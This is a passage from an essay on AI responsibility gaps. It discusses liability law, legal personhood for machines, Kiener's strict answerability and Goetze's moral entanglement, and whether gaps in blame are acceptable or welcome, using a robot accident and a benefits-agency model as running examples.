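California has taken a narrower step with AB 316, a state law in force since January 2026. Defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it, which is the stronger part of Matthias's argument. An injured person who sues for negligence still has to prove carelessness.

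### What payment leaves out

A pedestrian who receives €90,000 may still not know why the robot hit them. Goetze (2022) objects in *Mind the Gap* that strict liability "solves the wrong problem". Because it deliberately avoids the question of blame, it gives no basis for judging the people who pay. It also has no equivalent of praise, so it cannot settle whether engineers deserve credit for the good their systems do.

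Since 1974, a public scheme in New Zealand has covered accidental injuries regardless of fault, and in return injured people have mostly given up the right to sue for compensation. They don't have to win a court case to get help, but they can be paid without anyone having to explain the accident to them. Private settlements can also compensate people without an explanation. Uber settled with members of Elaine Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash in Tempe, long before investigators published their findings.

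Payment may not prevent the next accident either. A maker that can cover accidents for three cents per delivery has no financial reason to fit a sensor that costs five cents per delivery. The objection is a reason to ask for more than payment, but payment is still needed because an apology doesn't cover costs such as a hip replacement.

### Making the machine a legal person

Some people have suggested that machines should be liable themselves. Custers and colleagues note that the European Parliament's legal affairs committee raised the possibility of giving robots and AI systems legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and sue or be sued. It was unclear which rights and duties these machines would have, and the European Commission never put the idea on its agenda.

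A legal person can pay only what it owns. If the maker registers each robot as a separate person with €1,000 in its account, the pedestrian could win in court and still lose €89,000, while the maker's money stays safe. Compulsory insurance would fix that, but the law can require an owner to insure a robot without making the robot a person, as it does with cars. Bankruptcy would not make the robot suffer, so personhood would not help with blame either, and it would give the pedestrian nobody new to ask for reasons.

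The idea makes more sense when courts can't reach an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent may keep operating after its owner dies, or that people may hide their control of it behind anonymous shell companies or decentralised networks. It might then help to let courts seize the agent's assets directly, as they can seize a ship whose owner is abroad. But more people might hide if doing so limited their losses. It would be safer to forbid agents without an identifiable owner where possible, and reserve seizure for any that operate anyway.

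### Owing an answer without being at fault

Kiener argues that people can be answerable for harm even when they do not deserve blame for it. Under his theory of strict moral answerability, a person must answer for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they fulfilled that duty perfectly.

Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener assumes that the driver was careful and could not have foreseen the accident. But the driver caused it, and every driver has a duty to guard against hitting people, so if the child's parents ask, he must explain his part, assure them that he took care, and acknowledge what happened. It may be enough to say that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control.

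The argument for this has four steps:

1. A reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it recommends. It becomes a reason to do the next best thing. Kiener takes this from Gardner, whose example is a parent who fails to take the children to the beach and now has a reason to take them tomorrow.
2. The driver took the care that his duty required, but the harm that the duty was supposed to prevent still happened. He therefore also has a reason to do the next best thing.
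3. If he dismissed the child's death as bad luck that had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the family with disrespect and adding a new harm to the first.
4. He can avoid this by answering the family's questions, so he owes them an answer.

Kiener offers this as the best explanation of what people expect from the driver, not as a proof. The philosopher David Shoemaker rejects the conclusion because he thinks people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident does not reflect the driver's. The parents can ask the driver for something they cannot ask of a passer-by, such as an assurance that he was paying attention. This is some evidence for Kiener's view, against the objection that a driver who walks away is merely callous, like a passer-by who refuses to comfort the parents.

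Drivers who show that they were careful are protected from blame under strict answerability, though they must still answer for the harm. Showing this would make no difference under strict liability.

Kiener also challenges people who think that AI creates responsibility gaps to say what blame would add once everyone involved has given the victims a proper answer. He accepts that blame may be appropriate if the answers reveal that somebody was careless, but thinks people should not go looking for it beforehand. His challenge is hard to meet when nobody was at fault. The pedestrian can reasonably want money, an explanation and a safer robot, but is not entitled to have someone to blame.

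### How far back the duty to answer goes

Kiener concludes that AI leaves many people responsible, because he thinks even a tiny contribution is enough to make someone responsible. This is more plausible for some contributors than for others.

An engineer who wrote the robot's rule for swerving clearly contributed to the accident, but it is much less clear whether a worker who labelled one of the 100,000 street images in its training data did. If the robot would have behaved the same way without that image, the worker made no difference to the accident. The same may be true of each of the other images, although the robot could not have moved at all if all of them had been missing. So if a cause has to make a difference, nobody may be answerable for the labels. If any share in the process counts, everyone who labelled even one image is answerable to the pedestrian, which seems excessive.

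It is also hard to say whether officials cause harm when they decide not to act. Suppose a regulator considered a lower speed limit for robots and reasonably decided against it. The regulator caused nothing if causing means transferring energy, but may have contributed as much as the engineer if it means making a difference. Kiener leaves such questions about omissions aside, but they affect many of the people on his list, including safety consultants and compliance officers.

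The causation condition also makes the duty to answer depend on luck. In one of Kiener's examples, a car crashes because Dan's settings make it speed up. If they had not, a fault in Carol's backup system would have made it speed up instead. Kiener concludes that only Dan must answer to the victims. He may be right about what Carol owes these victims, but investigators should not look only at Dan, because Carol's system could easily cause the next crash.

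The other condition, the duty to guard against the harm, limits the number of people better. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI has a general duty to guard against its normal risks. That seems too broad for a person who only draws boxes around bicycles. They have a duty to draw the boxes carefully, but guarding against collisions is the job of people who know what the robot will do. If only those people owe the pedestrian an answer, the list might contain the maker, a few of its engineers and the operator, which is still several parties but few enough to question them all.

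### Taking responsibility on purpose

Someone could also volunteer to answer for the harm. Kiener and the philosopher David Enoch have argued that people can make themselves responsible simply by declaring that they are, much as they can give permission by consenting.

In 2015 Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior military commander accept blame and punishment in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. But blame requires fault, so whether commanders deserve it depends on whether they were careless, not on whether they agreed to accept it. People can, however, take on a duty to explain harm or pay for it without having done anything wrong, as insurers do when they agree to cover losses.

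Kiener argues that volunteering often doesn't create responsibility out of nothing, because the volunteer was already responsible. When many people owe the pedestrian an answer, picking one of them seems arbitrary unless that person has stepped forward. The robot company's head of safety could step forward by offering to answer all the pedestrian's questions. This only works if the head of safety can find out the answers, since a volunteer without access to the robot's records is offering to be a moral crumple zone.

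Public figures often say that they take full responsibility and then do nothing. Goetze (2021), in *Moral entanglement*, distinguishes three things the phrase can mean: accepting fault, taking on obligations, and fulfilling them. If nobody was at fault for an accident, anyone who accepted fault would be saying something false, and obligations that nobody fulfils do little to help the person harmed.

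Goetze also thinks that taking responsibility can be a duty. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, the parents should apologise and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger might, they would be failing to act as parents. Goetze calls their connection to the child's behaviour moral entanglement. Because it is hard to say where the parents' influence ends and the child's own behaviour begins, the parents have a reason to do some of what a person at fault would have to do.

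The people who build AI systems are in a similar position. They choose the training data, design the rewards that shape what a system learns, and decide when its training is complete. Their intentions therefore influence behaviour they did not choose. When a system causes harm, Goetze says, they should apologise, explain what happened, help to make amends, and change the system or how they build such systems. Like the owners of a dog that rescues someone, they may also take some credit when a system does good.

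Goetze's account naturally describes how many engineers would feel after the robot accident, but it is less reliable as a rule for what they owe. Entanglement is stronger the more the connection matters to a person's identity, so an engineer who sees the work as just a job would owe the pedestrian less than a devoted colleague who did exactly the same work. Entanglement also arises because it is unclear how far a person's influence extends, so keeping better records might weaken the duty. Kiener's theory avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on how people see themselves.

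Individual engineers may have left the company or have no power to change the robot. The company can keep records, pay compensation and order changes, so it should usually be the first to take responsibility. It will still need a person to talk to the pedestrian.

### Accepting the loss

Friedman (2024), in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, separates writers who doubt that gaps exist from those who accept that they do but see little reason for concern. Simpson and Müller's argument about autonomous weapons fits the second view. They start from ordinary engineering, where society sets a tolerance level for how often something may fail, since no bridge can withstand every flood. The builder is to blame if a bridge falls because it did not meet the standard, and the people who set the standard are to blame if it was too low. Nobody is to blame if a bridge that met a reasonable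 standard falls in an exceptional flood.

Simpson and Müller argue that the same is true of weapons, and that the more important question is whether a weapon redistributes risk fairly. The benefits agency illustrates why an average is not enough. Suppose 10,000 claimants are entitled to their money, and 1,000 of them are seasonal workers:

| Who decides | Seasonal workers wrongly refused | Others wrongly refused | Total |
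|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 180 of 9,000 (2%) | 200 (2%) |
| A model | 90 of 1,000 (9%) | 10 of 9,000 (0.1%) | 100 (1%) |

The model halves the number of errors and would meet a 1% tolerance level, but it also makes seasonal workers more than four times as likely to lose money they are entitled to. If the agency treats these losses as nobody's fault, it is asking mostly seasonal workers to bear them.

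Experts can measure the 9%, but they have no special knowledge of whether it is fair. They may also work for the supplier, and they are unlikely to be seasonal workers. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that the public should deliberate about which decisions require a human, and the same argument applies to tolerance levels. A simple vote would not be enough, though, because the 9,000 claimants who gain from the model could outvote the 1,000 who lose. Parliament could instead require the agency to stay below a limit for every group, and have experts check whether it does. The public could then also blame Parliament if the limit turned out to be careless.

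The philosopher Peter Königs asked in 2022 why a responsibility gap would be a problem. One familiar answer is Danaher's worry that people will lose trust in the law if it punishes no one. Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, reports Königs's reply that authorities can impose sanctions to prevent future harm rather than as retribution, and that this can satisfy the public's wish for justice. After the robot accident, for example, a regulator could take every robot of that model off the streets until the maker has improved it.

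Gogoshin goes further and argues that blame and praise are flawed and often harmful practices, so AI threatens little that is worth protecting. Gogoshin still thinks nobody should get away with grave and malicious harm, but believes justice need not involve punishment.

Both arguments are persuasive about blame for faultless harm but less so about the other forms of responsibility, partly because a forward-looking approach depends on them. A regulator cannot tell when the robots are safe again unless somebody explains why one of them swerved, and somebody must be responsible for improving it.

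### Reasons to welcome a gap

Danaher has himself defended some responsibility gaps. In a 2022 paper, he considers tragic choices, in which a person has to sacrifice one important value or obligation for another. Suppose two patients need the last ventilator in a hospital and have equally strong claims to it. The doctor will fail one of them and may never stop wondering whether it should have been the other. According to Danaher, people cope with such choices by pretending that they are not tragic, passing them on to somebody else, or making them and living with the consequences. Passing them on to a machine has an advantage because the machine does not suffer, which allows "delegation with reduced moral and psychological costs" (quoted in Munch, Mainz and Bjerring 2023).

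But somebody has to tell the machine how to choose. If a hospital sets it to save the patient with more years left to live, people at the hospital have made a tragic choice in advance, and for many more than two patients. They may find this easier because they never meet the patients, though it is unclear whether that is an advantage. Hospitals can also help doctors without a machine. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many planned separate triage committees so that the doctors treating a patient would not have to decide alone.

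Munch and colleagues argue that responsibility gaps can be good even when no choice is tragic. They imagine a government that can have either its staff or an AI system decide who gets financial aid. Both would make the same number and kinds of errors. But some staff would do wrong, for instance by being reckless, which is bad for them as well as for the applicants. These staff may feel guilty or lose their jobs. If nobody is responsible for the system's errors, the government can spare its staff these harms by using the system.

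They also think that doing wrong is bad for the wrongdoer, even if it has no consequences for them. Suppose your daughter, Anna, and another person, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked and the other only defended herself, and nobody will ever find out which. Most parents would still hope that Anna was not the attacker.

One objection is that people who no longer make decisions also lose the chance to do good. Munch and colleagues reply that avoiding wrong can matter more. For example, one recruiter might judge two applications correctly, while another judges three correctly and rejects a fourth out of racial prejudice. If each correct decision earned 10 points and each wrong one lost 10, both would score 20, but most people would rather be the first recruiter.

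Munch and colleagues claim only that this is one reason to prefer the machine, and it seems to be a weak one. Suppose that in the earlier hospital example the program missed eleven cancers in every thousand scans and the doctors missed ten. Hardly anyone would accept an extra missed cancer just so that fewer doctors would have been careless. The reason could matter if the program and the doctors were otherwise equally good, but they rarely would be, because a patient can ask a doctor to explain a mistake.

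The argument also assumes that using the system leaves nobody responsible. Munch and colleagues accept that a government is plausibly at least partly responsible for the actions of a system it introduces. If the government chose the system knowing that it would refuse aid to some people who were entitled to it, responsibility may only have moved from the staff to whoever approved the system.

### A person who bears the weight

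Susienka thinks that something is missing when a machine makes a life-changing decision, even a correct one. When a judge sends someone to prison or an insurer refuses to pay for a life-saving treatment, the person affected is entitled to a human decision-maker who understands what the decision will mean for their life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight of the decision. It is part of recognition respect, the respect people are owed simply because they are human. A machine cannot give this respect because it is not vulnerable in the way people are and cannot take responsibility.

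According to Susienka, people also harm themselves when they hand over such decisions. A judge who has to sentence a defendant may start to wonder whether the law is too harsh, whereas one who reads out a computer's result has less reason to. If citizens leave more and more of these judgments to machines, they may stop feeling responsible for their society.

Susienka's view conflicts directly with Danaher's. Danaher sees the doubts that trouble a doctor who has one ventilator for two patients as a burden, but Susienka would see them partly as a sign that the doctor is taking both patients seriously. A family might well agree with Susienka, because they may find it easier to accept a choice that a doctor struggled with than one that nobody struggled with.

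Susienka's argument goes too far in objecting that AI judges people by statistics about others, and that probability reveals nothing about an individual case. Doctors also learn from earlier patients, and a patient has good reason to care whether the chance of cancer is 5% or 95%. The more convincing complaint is that a statistical system may ignore facts specific to one person, such as why a claimant moved house twice.

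Human decisions can also lead to deaths. In the original version of the hospital example, the program halves the number of missed cancers, so a patient who insists on a doctor's reading alone doubles their risk of a missed cancer. Respect for patients cannot require hospitals to impose that risk on everyone. Susienka objects to reporting a machine's conclusion without endorsing it as one's own. A doctor can avoid this and still use the program's reading, by discussing it with the patient and then taking responsibility for the treatment they choose together.

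Signing the letter would not be enough to meet that standard. The caseworker with 2.4 minutes per file bears very little of the moral weight of stopping someone's income. With 20 minutes, they could find out what the money is for and whether the claimant has any other income.

The hospital with one ventilator could use a published rule to rank the patients, as long as a doctor who knows them can object when the rule leaves out something important. The same doctor should tell the family what happened and why. This would be hard on the doctor, as Danaher argues, but the family would have someone to ask.
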